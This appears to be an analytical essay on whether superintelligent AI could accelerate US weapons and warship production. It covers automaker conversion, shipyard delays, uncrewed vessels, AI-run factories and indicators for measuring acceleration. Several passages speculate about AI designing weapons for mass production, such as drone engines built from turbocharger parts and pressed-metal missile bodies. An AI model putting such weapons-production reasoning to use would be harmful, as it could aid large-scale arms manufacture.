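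The 22 days may leave out some of the preparation. The two companies announced their partnership on 16 June, according to Bloomberg Government's *GM Held Talks With RTX, L3Harris on Boosting Munitions Output* (2026), 73 days before the first delivery. Neither company said how many parts were delivered, so the delivery is evidence of a fast start but not of mass production. It shows that a car maker that already has the right machines can produce a precise metal part for a difficult-to-make missile within weeks.

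The main constraints on Patriot production are seekers and rocket motors, not housings. 정 (2026), in *1000억달러 주문에도 미사일 부족"⋯美 방산업계 병목*, cites a Wall Street Journal forecast that much of the additional missile output will arrive only after 2028. Making housings faster would bring that date forward only if housings were among the parts delaying the missiles.

Reaching agreements has also taken time. Reuters' *Pentagon approaches automakers, manufacturers to boost weapons production, WSJ reports* (2026) describes talks with GM and Ford that began before the Iran war. Officials asked whether the companies could shift quickly to defense work. The barriers they identified included contracting requirements and bidding processes, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Urges Ford Motor Company to Build Weapons as Fears Grow*.

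By late November, the Pentagon was asking car makers to help with drones too. Jalopnik's *Department Of Defense Wants Ford And GM To Make Drones* (2026) quotes a report that the car makers would supply parts to drone companies, and that GM was considering making motors about the size of a riding lawn mower's. The car makers' responses were "mixed". Ford confirmed talks about vehicles and other defense products, according to Gomes's *Ford in talks with the Pentagon to supply military vehicles* (2026).

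### Why a small share of industry matters

Binder's growth model seems to suggest that conversion hardly helps. The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets. Binder let the model's planner dismantle any of them and use the components elsewhere, with some loss of value. If half the value survived, for example, a $100 million car factory would provide $50 million of construction, machinery and electronics for other uses. Even with unrealistically small losses, energy output doubled only a few months sooner.

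His first reason is that most existing capital is making things people need, and his model doesn't allow living standards to fall. His second is that much of the rest is housing, which is little use for building factories. Postponing purchases of cars and other durable goods also makes almost no difference, because they account for less than 2 percent of consumption.

That result doesn't carry over to arms, because weapons use a much smaller share of industry than energy does. Suppose weapons plants make up a share s of industrial capacity, and the government converts a fraction f of everything else. If a converted plant is e times as productive as a weapons plant of the same size, weapons output rises to:

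1 + e·f·(1−s)/s times its original level

With s at 1 percent, f at 10 percent and e at one half, weapons output rises about sixfold, although converting the same plants could barely change the size of the whole economy. Car buyers could also wait longer than hospitals or shops, since most already have a car that will run for another year or two.

The car industry alone is large compared with missile production. AI 2027 describes a scenario in which factories make robots instead of 100,000 cars a month. At $40,000 each, those cars would be worth $48 billion a year, while the Pentagon requested about $30 billion for missiles and munitions in fiscal 2025. But dollar value is a poor measure of what a plant can make, and extra missile bodies are useless without enough rocket motors.

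### Choosing weapons that fit the plant

Conversion works best when most of the weapon resembles something the plant already makes. The table gives a rough judgment for plants run by carmakers and their suppliers.

| Weapon | What converted plants could provide | What would still be scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Light military vehicles | Nearly the whole vehicle | Armor and military electronics |
| Small drones | Frames, motors, wiring and assembly | Magnets, chips and explosives |
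| Artillery shells | Steel bodies | Explosives, propellant and fuzes |
| Simple cruise missiles | Bodies, wings and assembly | Jet engines, guidance and warheads |
| Patriot interceptors | Housings and other metal parts | Seekers and rocket motors |

Light vehicles are the easiest case. GM has already offered vehicles based on its Chevrolet Colorado pickup to the military, according to Playtech's *De la mașini la drone militare*. GM and Ford are now competing to supply the Army's next tactical vehicles, with prototypes due by 30 March 2027. A modified pickup can use the existing supply chain and most of the same tests, but it is a poor substitute for missiles.

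Superhuman engineering could add the most by designing weapons around the machines that already exist. Engineers normally choose a weapon and then build tools to make it. A superintelligence could instead start with a list of every available machine, including its accuracy and idle hours, and search for a useful weapon whose parts those machines could make. It could also redesign difficult parts until the machines could make nearly every part.

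Human designers have already used this approach for Ukraine's Flamingo cruise missile. Its maker, Fire Point, chose a simple fiberglass body and reportedly used old jet engines from training aircraft. In August 2025 the company claimed to be making about one missile a day. Reusing engines avoids the wait for new ones, but the supply of old engines is limited.

Pressed metal bodies could be even easier to make in large numbers. A press that strikes ten times a minute for 6,000 hours a year makes 3.6 million panels. If a small cruise missile used 12 of them, one press could supply bodies for 300,000 missiles a year, once toolmakers had cut the dies. Those missiles would also need 300,000 engines and guidance systems and, at 20 kilograms each, 6,000 tons of explosive.

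A superintelligence might design an engine for attack drones around parts that car suppliers can make in huge numbers. These suppliers make tens of millions of turbochargers a year, each with a small turbine that spins at very high speed in hot exhaust gas. Model-aircraft builders have already used turbocharger parts in tiny jet engines. The drone engine would probably burn more fuel than a specialized one, and engineers would have to run it on a test stand, but it would only have to last a few hours.

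## Building warships faster

Car plants can't build submarines, though they can press panels for cruise missiles. Only two American shipyards, Electric Boat in Connecticut and Newport News in Virginia, build nuclear-powered warships, and both are years behind schedule. In the 2000s, American yards took 5 to 6 years to build a destroyer or a submarine. By April 2026 they needed 9 to 10, according to *Challenges Facing the Navy's and Coast Guard's Shipbuilding Programs* (Labs, 2026), testimony from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). In November, CBO raised that figure to 10 to 11 years, according to PortNews' *US Navy's 30-year shipbuilding plan to cost $54bn a year* (2026).

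### A submarine from first order to delivery

The USS *Massachusetts*, a Virginia-class attack submarine, joined the fleet in early 2026. Its history shows where the years go.

| Stage | Months | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| First long-lead money to full funding | 24 | Suppliers start on the reactor and heavy forgings |
| Full funding to keel ceremony | 50 | Suppliers make parts, and both yards build hull sections |
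| Keel ceremony to launch | 38 | Crews join the sections and connect pipes and cables |
| Launch to delivery | 21 | Crews finish the interior, test the reactor and run sea trials |
| Total | 133 | |

Much of this work has to happen in order. A forge must shape and heat-treat a large block of steel before anyone can machine it, and crews can't close a hull section until the biggest machinery is inside. They can't test the reactor plant until its pipes and wiring are complete.

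Space also limits how many people can work at once. Suppose a compartment needs 12,000 hours of work and has room for six people. If six people each work 40 hours a week, the job takes 50 weeks. A second team can't fit in at the same time, but three teams working separate shifts would finish in 17 weeks. Six human-sized robots working nonstop at human speed would need 12 weeks.

Shipbuilders avoid the crowding by doing as much work as possible before they close the hull. By an industry rule of thumb, a job that takes one hour in a workshop takes three hours in an open hull section and eight in the finished ship. If a yard does 60 percent of its jobs in the workshop, 30 percent in open sections and 10 percent in the finished ship, the average job takes 2.3 hours. If late parts move 20 percent of all jobs from the workshop to the finished ship, the average rises to 3.7 hours, and the same submarine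 needs about 60 percent more labor. Good scheduling therefore saves a shipyard much more labor than it takes to write the schedule.

### How late the ships are

In the GAO testimony *Navy and Coast Guard Shipbuilding*, Oakley (2026) reports that delays to the latest version of the Navy's main destroyer grew within a year from 8–33 months to 22–58 months. The table combines GAO's and CBO's figures with the carrier delay from Kazianis (2026), *China Is Launching A New Aircraft Carrier Every 20 Months*.

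| Program | Goal | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia attack submarines | Two a year | 1.1 a year, and four years late on average |
| First Columbia missile submarine | Delivery in 2027 | At least 18 months late |
| Flight III destroyers | Contract dates | 22–58 months late |
| First Constellation frigate | Service in 2026 | 2029 at the earliest |
| Aircraft carrier *Doris Miller* | Delivery in 2032 | 2034 |

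Sources disagree about whether submarine production is improving. Australia's defense minister insists that the rate is "absolutely increasing", according to The Straits Times' *Australia criticises US Congressional Budget Office over AUKUS comments*. Australia has a stake in the answer because it plans to buy Virginia-class boats. Head Topics' *US Virginia-class submarine production stays at 1.1 per year despite AUKUS claims* (2026), a repost of an Australian newspaper report, cites a Pentagon official and another person with the latest data, who both said the rate was still 1.1 boats a year in the September quarter.

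The head of Australia's submarine agency said the build rate had risen 10 percent in 2026 and would rise another 10 percent in 2027, which may explain some of the disagreement. At that pace, production would rise from 1.1 boats a year to two in 2032, when the Navy expects to reach that rate. That would be a real improvement, but it would come far too slowly to matter to a state with a two-year lead.

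Deliveries are a misleading guide to the current pace of construction. *U.S. Submarine Industrial Base Cuts Delays by 40%* (Gossrow, 2026) reports that the Navy expects to have received four Virginia-class boats in 14 months by early 2027. Those boats are late, happen to finish close together, and reflect work the yards have been doing since the 2010s.

### Design, parts, people and space

An unfinished design ruined the Constellation frigate program. The Navy committed more than $3.4 billion to six ships before completing the basic and functional design. More than three years after construction started, the functional design was only 87 percent complete, and the ship had grown from 7,300 to more than 7,800 tons. The Navy canceled four of the six in November 2025. A superintelligence that finished the design before construction started could have prevented most of the program's three-year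 delay, provided the Navy didn't change the design afterward.

The destroyers' delays are harder to explain this way. Their basic design dates from around 1980 and yards have built more than 70 of them, yet WorkBoat cites a CBO estimate that deliveries are running about five years late on average. The newest version has a different radar and more electrical power, which added design work, but yards were building each ship in about five years during the 2000s. Most of the slowdown since then must have other causes.

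Better design could still reduce the labor needed to build each ship. According to Labs, a larger hull allows straighter pipes and cable runs, which workers can install faster. Steel is cheap compared with skilled labor, so a superintelligent designer might make a surface ship roomier, which would also let more people work in it at once. Submarines offer less freedom because a wider pressure hull must be thicker to survive at the same depth.

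Late parts are partly a planning problem. A superintelligence could track the Navy's roughly 27,000 submarine suppliers and warn of a missing valve a year ahead. Administrative reform is already helping. Gossrow reports that the Navy has cut the time to certify vendors by up to 60 percent in some areas. But about 70 percent of the suppliers of critical submarine components have no competitor. When one of them is fully booked, a warning helps only if engineers can redesign the part or approve a second supplier in time.

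CBO judges that staffing is probably the largest cause of recent delays. The tonnage of naval ships under construction rose 80 percent between 2014 and 2024, while CBO's *The Congress, the Golden Fleet, and the Shipbuilding Industrial Base in 2026* (2026) finds that employment in building ships and boats has not grown since 1990. A generation of experienced workers has also been retiring.

High turnover keeps a workforce inexperienced even if its size stays the same. If 15 percent of workers leave each year and everyone is equally likely to leave, about 28 percent of the workforce has less than two years' experience. At 10 percent turnover, the share falls to 19 percent. The Ingalls yard in Mississippi was losing about 15 percent of its workers a year before it agreed to an immediate 18 percent pay rise, while Electric Boat and Bath Iron Works in Maine had reduced turnover to below 10 percent.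 Perfect instructions from an AI would make beginners more useful, but yards can also keep experienced workers without AI by raising pay.

Yard space looks like the most physical of the four limits. Kazianis quotes budget documents in which the Navy attributes the *Doris Miller*'s two-year delay to "construction-footprint constraints" at Newport News. But much of the shortage comes from late ships that occupy space for longer than planned, so his conclusion that money can't fix it seems too strong. The number of boats in assembly is the number started each year times the years each one takes, as with rocket motors in curing ovens.

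The *Massachusetts* spent 38 months between keel ceremony and launch. At that pace, the two yards together need room for about six boats to build two a year. If assembly took two years, they would need room for four. Perfect scheduling could therefore free about a third of the space without new construction.

A government can also fill freed shipyard space with new orders. The Navy wants 15 nuclear-powered battleships, and since neither Bath nor Ingalls is certified for nuclear construction, Newport News would do the final assembly. CBO's *The Navy's New Battleship Program* (2026) estimates that the 2027 shipbuilding plan would more than double the tonnage of large surface warships that yards must produce by 2035. An AI could point out the competing demands for yard space in seconds, but Congress and the Navy would still have to drop some of the planned work.

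### What a 230-fold lead measures

In a 2023 slide, the US Office of Naval Intelligence put China's shipbuilding capacity at about 23.2 million tons a year and America's at less than 100,000. The famous ratio of roughly 230 to one comes from these figures. It mostly compares capacity to build merchant ships, which the United States has almost stopped building.

The ratio is an odd measure of naval strength. UN trade figures for the same year put deliveries at about 33 million gross tons of shipping from Chinese yards, 18 million from South Korean yards and 10 million from Japanese yards. Against an American figure of 100,000 tons, South Korea would lead the United States 180-fold and Japan would lead it 100-fold, but nobody expects Japan to build 100 times as many warships.

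China's present lead in warship production is far smaller than 230-fold. CSIS counted 39 warships totaling about 550,000 tons from China's four largest naval yards between 2019 and 2023, or about 110,000 tons a year. CBO puts the US Navy's construction in 2024 at 123,000 tons. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because CBO weighs ships empty, includes support ships and spreads each ship's tonnage over its scheduled building time, but they are enough to rule out a gap that large.

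The merchant yards would still matter in a long war. They have docks, cranes, engine makers and hundreds of thousands of workers, and several of them already build warships alongside container ships. China could use them to repair damaged ships or to build landing ships and transports. It couldn't easily build nuclear submarines in most of them, for the same reasons that Americans can't build nuclear submarines in Mississippi.

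### What the best yards achieve with today's technology

The *Jeongjo the Great*, the first destroyer of South Korea's newest class, carries the Aegis combat system, as American destroyers do, and took 61 months from contract to delivery in November 2024. Japan's *Maya*, another Aegis destroyer, took 35 months from keel-laying to commissioning, while the first American Flight III destroyer, the *Jack H. Lucas*, took 43 months from keel-laying to delivery. The gap between yards is therefore fairly small once assembly starts. The United States loses more time before assembly and on the ships that came after the *Lucas*.

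China's advantage also comes more from building many ships at once than from building each one quickly. Its first Type 055, a destroyer of about 12,000 tons, took roughly five years to build. But the Dalian yard launched two of the class on one day in July 2018, and the navy commissioned all eight ships of the first batch within about three years.

The Korean build time is about the same as that of American yards in the 2000s. The comparisons across countries and across decades therefore both suggest that the best-organized yards known, with an experienced workforce and existing technology, take about half as long as American yards do now. A superintelligence should at least match that. Labs estimates that if construction had never slowed, the US fleet would average 20 more ships between 2026 and 2030. The Navy had 286 ships in November 2026, so returning to the old pace would add about 7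 percent to the fleet, and that gain would take years to accumulate.

Shipbuilding knowledge also spreads slowly unless experienced people move with it. When the Coast Guard wanted medium icebreakers quickly, it ordered the first two from a yard in Finland, whose companies have built about 60 percent of the world's icebreakers. The heavy icebreaker it is having built in the United States will take at least ten years from funding to service, compared with five for one built in the 1970s.

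The South Korean company Hanwha is attempting the transfer in the other direction. It bought the Philly Shipyard in Philadelphia in 2024 and plans to raise output from fewer than two ships a year to as many as 20. Its $5 billion plan includes two more docks and three quays, which suggests that one of the world's best shipbuilders does not believe organization alone could deliver a tenfold increase.

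### Software, robots and longer shifts

Ship OS, the Navy's $448 million shipyard software program, relies on the data company Palantir. The Navy says that in trials, Electric Boat cut the time to plan a submarine schedule from 160 hours to under ten minutes, and Portsmouth Naval Shipyard cut the time to review materials from weeks to under an hour.

The first result is a thousandfold acceleration of real cognitive work, as the fast view predicts. But if a yard made such a plan every week, it would save only about 8,300 hours a year, or 0.03 percent of the nearly 29 million hours at which Gossrow puts total submarine construction in 2026. The software will make a significant difference only if it also improves the schedules, for example by getting parts to the workshop before the hull closes. The 14 percent rise in HII's throughput in 2025 is more relevant to that question, although new workers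 and outsourcing contributed to the rise.

Robots have produced fewer results so far. Large yards have used machines to weld flat steel panels for decades, but curved and confined sections are harder to automate. HD Hyundai and the American company Persona AI planned to have a prototype humanoid welder by the end of 2026 and to use it in yards from 2027. Even automating all welding would have a limited effect on its own. If welding takes 15 percent of the labor in a ship, the same number of workers could then build about 18 percent more ships.

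Ordinary management sped up work on the first Columbia-class submarine in 2026. Early that year, Vice Admiral Rob Gaucher, who runs the Navy's submarine programs, divided the remaining work by the hours the yard was completing each week. At that rate, the submarine would have taken about four more years, pushing delivery to 2030. Gossrow (2026) reports in *USS District of Columbia (SSBN-826) Back on Track for 2028 Delivery* that the weekly rate had doubled by 20 July and was nearly 2.5 times the earlier pace by November. Gossrow credits round-the-clock shifts, higher wages, better yard equipment and closer work with suppliers.

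At 2.5 times the old pace, the work remaining as of November would take about 14 months, which makes delivery in 2028 plausible. Defense Daily's *Delivering First Columbia-class Sub By 2028 Still Hard But More Achievable* reports that Gaucher still calls it difficult. The last stages of building a submarine are mostly tests that run in sequence, so extra labor speeds them up less than it speeds up welding.

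This recovery is good evidence for the fast side. If an admiral can more than double the work rate on the country's most complicated ship in a few months, a superintelligence could surely find similar gains elsewhere. But the yard may have had more work available because the submarine's long-delayed bow section had arrived from Newport News. It may also have moved workers from Virginia-class boats. Total construction hours rose by about 30 percent in 2026, much less than hours on this submarine did.

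### Getting existing ships back to sea

A state with a two-year lead couldn't finish a submarine started on the first day, even at the fastest pace ever achieved. It could finish boats already in assembly and repair those waiting for maintenance. A third of America's 48 attack submarines were in or awaiting maintenance in April 2026, while the Navy's goal is a fifth. Meeting that goal would make about six more available, which is more than five years of new production at the current rate. CBO estimates that meeting a similar goal for destroyers would make 12 more destroyers available.

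Repair should suit AI better than construction, because every ship arrives with different faults and planners have to match people, docks and spare parts to each ship. Public yards finished only 11 percent of submarine overhauls on time between fiscal 2016 and 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Navy Says Submarine Maintenance Delays Fell Over 40% in FY26* (2026).

Progress has been quick here too, though two accounts of the same talk by Gaucher disagree on the figures. Gossrow reports that the total delay fell from 1,400 days in fiscal 2024 to 800 and then 500. Breaking Defense reports that it stayed at 1,400 in 2025 and fell to 780 in 2026, which better fits Gaucher's claim of "more than 40 percent improvement". He credited much of the gain to spare parts the Navy had bought over the previous few years, so even this improvement depended on orders placed well in advance.

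### Smaller ships and ships without crews

The obvious way around crowded shipyards is to build vessels that don't need them. Simpler crewed ships are a cautious version of this. The Navy's new frigate will be about 40 percent smaller than the Constellation, and Labs thinks yards that don't now build for the Navy could take part. But the Coast Guard's offshore patrol cutter is a reason not to expect too much. An inexperienced builder and an unstable design delayed the first ship by more than five years, and the builder eventually stopped work.

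Ukraine's Magura V5, an uncrewed boat, is 5.5 meters long, costs about $300,000 and carries roughly 300 kilograms of explosive. In February 2024 these boats sank a Russian missile corvette and a large landing ship within two weeks, and Russia moved much of its Black Sea Fleet away from Crimea. An American destroyer costs about $2.5 billion, enough to buy more than 8,000 Maguras.

| Vessel | Length | Cost | Production |
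|---|---|---|---|
| Magura V5, Ukraine | 5.5 m | About $300,000 | In combat since 2023, total secret |
| GARC, United States | 5 m | At least $160 million committed to the program | Dozens a month in 2025, according to Reuters |
| Ghost Shark submarine, Australia | About the size of a bus | A$1.7 billion for "dozens" and their support | Three prototypes, then production from 2026 |
| *Defiant*, United States | 55 m | No settled production price | One prototype, 2025 |
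| Orca submarine, United States | 26 m | About $620 million for the first five | First test vehicle in December 2023 |

DARPA's *Defiant* comes closest to what a superintelligence might design. Its engineers left out beds, toilets and everything else that people need, which made the hull simple enough for a small boatbuilder in Washington State to build. The Orca also has no crew, but it ran three years late and 64 percent over budget. Software has also caused problems. In a 2025 test off California, one American drone boat stalled and another ran into it. A superintelligence should be able to fix such faults quickly.

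Physics restricts small boats more stubbornly. A hull that pushes through the water, instead of skimming over it, needs steeply rising power above a speed of about:

v = 1.34 × √L

where v is in knots and L is the length at the waterline in feet. That is about 5 knots for a 16-foot boat, 18 for a 180-foot one and 29 for a destroyer. A small boat can skim faster than this, but it burns fuel quickly and suffers in high waves. The Magura's range is about 500 miles, enough for the Black Sea, while Guam is some 1,700 miles from Taiwan.

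Small uncrewed vessels can't carry the large radar and power supply needed to defend a fleet against ballistic missiles. They can't land troops, board a suspicious ship or launch fighter jets. Nor can they replace a Columbia-class submarine, which carries 16 nuclear missiles and stays hidden for months. When something breaks far from port, nobody is aboard to fix it. These vessels are much better at scouting, laying mines, attacking ships near a coast and carrying extra missiles for a crewed ship to control.

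The Navy's latest plan includes 72 medium uncrewed vessels. If each carried two container launchers with four missiles apiece, they would hold 576 missiles, as many as six destroyers can. Ordinary yards might build those hulls within a few years. At the 2026 production rate of under 200 Tomahawks a year, filling the launchers once would take about three years.

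## How to tell whether AI is speeding up physical production

Work on the first Columbia-class submarine sped up in 2026 just as the Navy was introducing AI scheduling software, but Gossrow credits longer shifts, higher wages and better equipment. Anyone who claims that AI is speeding up physical production has to rule out explanations like these, and the figures companies usually announce don't help much with that.

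### Why the usual signs mislead

Investment in a factory shows what people expect it to do. Hadrian, which builds highly automated plants for defense parts, raised $1.37 billion in August and reported just under 3 million square feet of floor space (Hadrian 2026). Both figures could be the same even if its plants were no faster than ordinary ones.

Announced capacity figures are also expectations, and often vague. Divergent, which 3D-prints metal structures for missiles, is equipping a factory in Long Beach, California. Insinna (2026), in *3D printing company Divergent to produce Tomahawk structure at new factory*, reports the company's figure of more than 30,000 missile airframes a year. Stone, in *Divergent inaugure une usine de composants pour missiles*, gives about 20,000 for the same factory, from 64 printers that would each make about 300.

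Design can speed up without affecting deliveries. Divergent's chief executive claims in Axios' *America's arsenal of tomorrow* (2026) that his company and a contractor took a missile from requirements to first flight in 71 days. But a first flight takes only one missile. The printer for the new factory took 28 months to develop, according to Divergent (2026). Demirer and colleagues found that in software, AI raised the amount of code far more than the number of releases.

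Even a real rise in deliveries may have nothing to do with AI. Denain and Rivière compared how fast output grew before and after jumps in demand. American fighter output was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War buildup and 2.8-fold a year during it. American and European shell output was flat before the war in Ukraine and then grew 1.7-fold a year. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor was 1.4 to 2.2 times as high after demand jumped. A missile maker with many new orders could therefore double its growth factor without AI. Looser rules can have a similar effect, as they did for ventilators in 2020.

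### Ten indicators

The table lists measurements that are harder to explain away. Neither side has published forecasts for most of them, so the two middle columns are inferences from each side's arguments about the first three years after superintelligence.

| Indicator | Latest value | Fast view expects | Slow view expects | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction start to full output, for one type of plant | About 43 months at TSMC's first Arizona fab | Under a year | Two years or more | Site, permits and power arranged in advance |
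| Design freeze to rate production | 67 months for PrSM, counted from first firing to production approval | Under a year | Several years for new kinds of weapon | Simpler weapons, early approval |
| Physical tests per approved design | Five flights planned for the HACM missile, cut from seven | Fewer with each AI-designed weapon | Little change for unfamiliar designs | Officials accepting more risk |
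| Labor hours per unit | Roughly 20,000 for the first Ohio-built Fury drone | A fall much steeper than the learning curve | The usual learning curve | Buying more finished parts |
| Yearly output per dollar of physical capital | About $0.50 in US manufacturing in 2022 | At least double | A few percent more each year | Higher prices, extra shifts |
| Time to qualify a second supplier | Two to three years for a rocket motor | Months | A year or more | Easier parts, waived tests |
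| Robot price and working life | About $13,500 for a child-sized humanoid, working life uncertain | Cheap robots that run for years | Cheap robots that need frequent repair | Subsidies, light duty |
| Robot share of robot-making labor | No direct measure, but about 100 human hours per robot at one plant's targets | Nearly all, including at suppliers | High in final assembly only | Work moved to suppliers |
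| Doubling time of robot output | 6 months for humanoids, about 8 years for robot arms | Under a year even at millions of robots | Longer as output grows | Tiny starting numbers, sales for show |
| Price of machine tools and the wait for them | Weeks for standard machines, over a year for special ones | A sharp early rise, then a fall | Ordinary ups and downs | Booms in other industries |

The Fury is an uncrewed fighter aircraft made by Anduril. About 30 workers started building the first ones in Ohio in March 2026 and finished one 18 weeks later. At 40 hours a week each, that comes to about 21,600 hours of labor, some of which went into later aircraft. The figure excludes suppliers' work.

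The robot price is Binder's figure for a model by the Chinese company Unitree. The estimate of 100 hours uses Denain and Rivière's figures for RoboFab, a humanoid factory owned by the American company Agility. Agility plans for the factory to have 500 staff and make 10,000 robots a year, or 20 per worker. If the staff share fell while the suppliers' workforce grew, robots would be no closer to reproducing themselves.

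Forethought proposes measuring the speed of an industrial explosion by robot doubling time. That's a good measure once robots do most of the work, but in 2026 robot doubling time mainly reflects demand for demonstration models.

Labor hours can also be a misleading measure of capacity. The White House claims that Arsenal-2, a submarine-parts yard Anduril plans in Maryland, will add 9 million labor hours a year, according to The Maritime Executive's *Anduril and US Navy Invest $6.6B for New Submarine Manufacturing Yard*. If software halved the labor needed for each submarine section, the yard could deliver the same number of sections with 4.5 million hours, but it would look half as useful on this measure. Finished sections per year would be a better measure.

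How each indicator changes as AI improves matters more than its value today, which can't settle a dispute about far more capable AI. If labor hours, test counts and construction times barely change over several generations of much better AI, the slow view becomes more likely. The fast view could still be plausible for a while, but it would depend more on a breakthrough that hasn't happened.

### The record of AI-run factories

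Several American companies claim to run factories with AI or advanced software. The table compares their promises with what had happened by late November 2026.

| Plant | Promise | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Hadrian's Factory 3, Arizona | Launch in January 2026 | Opened in February 2026 |
| Hadrian's Factory 4, Alabama | First parts by the end of 2026, full operation by March 2028 | Opened in March 2026, began its first hiring round by early September |
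| Anduril's Arsenal-1, Ohio | Manufacturing from July 2026, about 50 Fury aircraft a year at first | Production began in March 2026, first aircraft finished on 27 July |
| Divergent's Long Beach factory | Open by the end of 2026, all 64 printers by mid-2028 | Staff had begun moving in |
| Agility's RoboFab | 10,000 humanoids a year | About 150 to 500 a year, as estimated in April 2026 |
| Anduril's Arsenal-2, Maryland | First operations in 2030 | Announced in October 2026 |

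Arsenal-1 has the best record. IMPO's *Anduril's First Fury Aircraft Rolls Off the Line at Ohio Facility* puts the start of production three months ahead of Anduril's original target. The company boasted that the plant hadn't existed 557 days before the first aircraft came off the line, according to Quwa's *Anduril Rolls First Ohio-Built FQ-44A Fury Off the Arsenal-1 Line* (2026). That is about 18 months, as long as Rheinmetall took to open its German shell plant, though Anduril counts from its announcement and Rheinmetall from groundbreaking.

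But robots had little to do with it. When reporters visited in March, a production manager described the line as "definitely automation-free to start", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril’s New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* (2026). The plant had 22 workstations and almost no fixed machinery, because Anduril wanted to expand quickly and keep the line easy to change. The company had also built Furies in California and trained the workers there. It says 94 percent of the aircraft's components are commercially available, including a business-jet engine. Arsenal-1 is therefore very little evidence about AI, though it is good evidence that a simple design shortens a factory's start.

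Anduril's output may not show whether AI is speeding up production. Defense News' *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program* (2026) reports a capacity of 150 aircraft a year, while the Air Force has considered buying only 100 to 150 for the first stage of its program, which has two suppliers. If Anduril delivers 40 in 2027, the reason could be a lack of orders.

Hadrian relies much more on automation. Breaking Defense (2025) quoted Hadrian's founder, Chris Power, as saying that the company's second factory took about five quarters to scale up. The Arizona plant opened at most a few weeks late, according to the dates in that article and in Expansion Solutions' *Hadrian Opens $200M AI-Powered Factory* (2026), but an opening ceremony is a poor measure of progress.

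Hadrian wants its Factory 4 to be about 80 percent automated, with jobs simple enough to teach in 30 days (*Navy, Hadrian launch partnership, open facility to build submarine parts*, Breaking Defense, 2026). Nearly six months after the ribbon-cutting, it was hiring managers and engineers and still building out the production facility (Everett, *Hadrian starts hiring at the Shoals submarine plant*, 2026). It aims to have 900 employees by the end of 2029, almost two years after it expects the plant to be fully operational. Hadrian also saved construction time by reusing a former railcar factory, and that saving was not due to AI.

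Public money makes the comparison even harder, because an ordinary parts supplier might also expand quickly with as much funding as Hadrian's plants are getting. The Navy is putting $900 million into engineering for three of them, according to Defense One's *Navy bets $900M on automated factories to boost submarine production* (2026).

In November Hadrian bought an old steel foundry in Pennsylvania. *Hadrian Buys Kutztown Foundry, Plans $300M Expansion* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that, according to Power, only four or five small businesses could still make such castings and all of them were "bottlenecked". We would expect this from the weak-link argument, because Hadrian had already made machining faster. The article also mentions a Navy assessment that found qualified capacity already exists in many areas, so some submarine delays may come from how the Navy and the yards place their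 orders.

Divergent is the most useful test case for supplier qualification. It is becoming a second source for the middle section of the Tomahawk cruise missile. According to Insinna, it had prototypes in June 2026 and aimed to start production in the first half of 2027, about 7 to 12 months later. That would be much faster than approving a second rocket motor. But a metal structure is easier to inspect than a block of propellant, and *Divergent Is Building a Factory Around 3D Printing* describes testing and qualification as a challenge the company is still working on with others.

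### Experiments that could isolate the effect of AI

A good experiment would put AI in charge of some workshops and leave similar ones alone. HII's Newport News yard could have done this with the 17 workshops it planned to bring under AI direction, by choosing their order at random and comparing those already under AI direction with those still waiting.

Seventeen workshops are enough to detect a large effect but not a small one. Suppose their output growth differs by about 20 percentage points for unrelated reasons. Comparing eight workshops with nine gives a standard error of:

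20 × √(1/8 + 1/9) ≈ 9.7 percentage points

An effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 27 points, for the experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The experiment could easily miss the 20 percent gain HII hoped for, but it would almost certainly detect a doubling, which is closer to what the fast view requires.

Lockheed Martin could run a similar comparison for missiles. In December 2025 it announced an automated Hadrian production cell for parts used in Patriot, THAAD and PrSM missiles (Lockheed Martin 2025). Hadrian is to install 24 machines at Lockheed's plant in Grand Prairie, Texas. Lockheed could make the same part in the automated cell and on ordinary machines, then compare hours, rejects and time to delivery. It should also count finished missiles, since if the automated cell gets scarce metal first, its output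 may rise only because the other machines stand idle.

Another approach is to follow one unchanged product through several generations of AI, but factories improve with practice anyway. In Lafond and colleagues' wartime data, labor hours fell 14 percent with each doubling of experience. If the Fury followed that pattern, then even without any help from AI, the 64th aircraft would take 60 percent fewer hours than the first. A plant could separate the effect of AI from that of practice by switching between the old and new AI from batch to batch, since practice would carry over while the software changed. Workers would remember some of what the new AI had taught them, so this method would slightly understate its benefit.

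Neither experiment measures how long a whole buildup takes. To test that, both sides could publish forecasts of delivery dates, stating the quantity and what counts as an accepted unit. Suppose the fast side gives a 60 percent chance that an AI-run plant reaches full output by a certain date, and the slow side gives 10 percent. Someone who initially considered both sides' models equally likely should become 86 percent confident in the fast side's model if the plant meets the date, and 31 percent confident if it doesn't. Ten such forecasts would be much more informative than one, provided the plants didn't all miss their dates for the same reason, such as a budget dispute.

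Companies have already set production dates that researchers can check. Factory 4 is due to make parts by the end of 2026, Divergent is due to start producing Tomahawk sections in the first half of 2027, and Anduril is due to deliver its first 1,000 ground-launched Barracudas that year. Researchers could compare the results with deliveries from conventional plants. They should record how long each project took as well as how late it was, because a company that trusts its AI may promise earlier dates. The Navy will need output data for Arsenal-2 anyway, because its payments depend on demonstrated production, according to Shephard Media's *Anduril’s $6.6bn wager on fixing America’s submarine bottleneck*.

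Forecasts of robot production also exist, but they overlap. Binder expects production to reach tens of millions within a few years of AGI. Denain and Rivière estimate from past demand shocks alone that production could reach 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 with ordinary people in charge, though their study of parts and factories points to lower numbers. Output of 15 million in 2030 would therefore fit either account. Denain and Rivière have also released a series of robotics questions with the forecasting site Metaculus. A question about electricity might distinguish the two accounts better, because Binder expects generation to double in about four years after AGI, or grow 19 percent a year, and a boom in robot sales could not produce that by itself.

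### Which signs would come early enough

The most reliable indicators, such as a plant reaching full output or a weapon passing its tests, appear only when the buildup is well under way. Orders for machine tools, gearboxes and electrical equipment come much earlier, as investment in plants did in the Second World War. Rivals could watch prices and waiting times for this equipment, although a state could disguise its purchases as a civilian investment boom.

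National growth figures would give almost no early warning. Binder calculates in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* that an economy could double in about twelve years even if investment in robot-run industry started at only 0.1 percent of GDP. A robot-run sector that started at 0.1 percent of output and doubled every year would reach 0.8 percent after three years, which would be hard to notice in national statistics, and 51 percent after nine. Someone tracking that sector separately could see the doubling in the first year or two.

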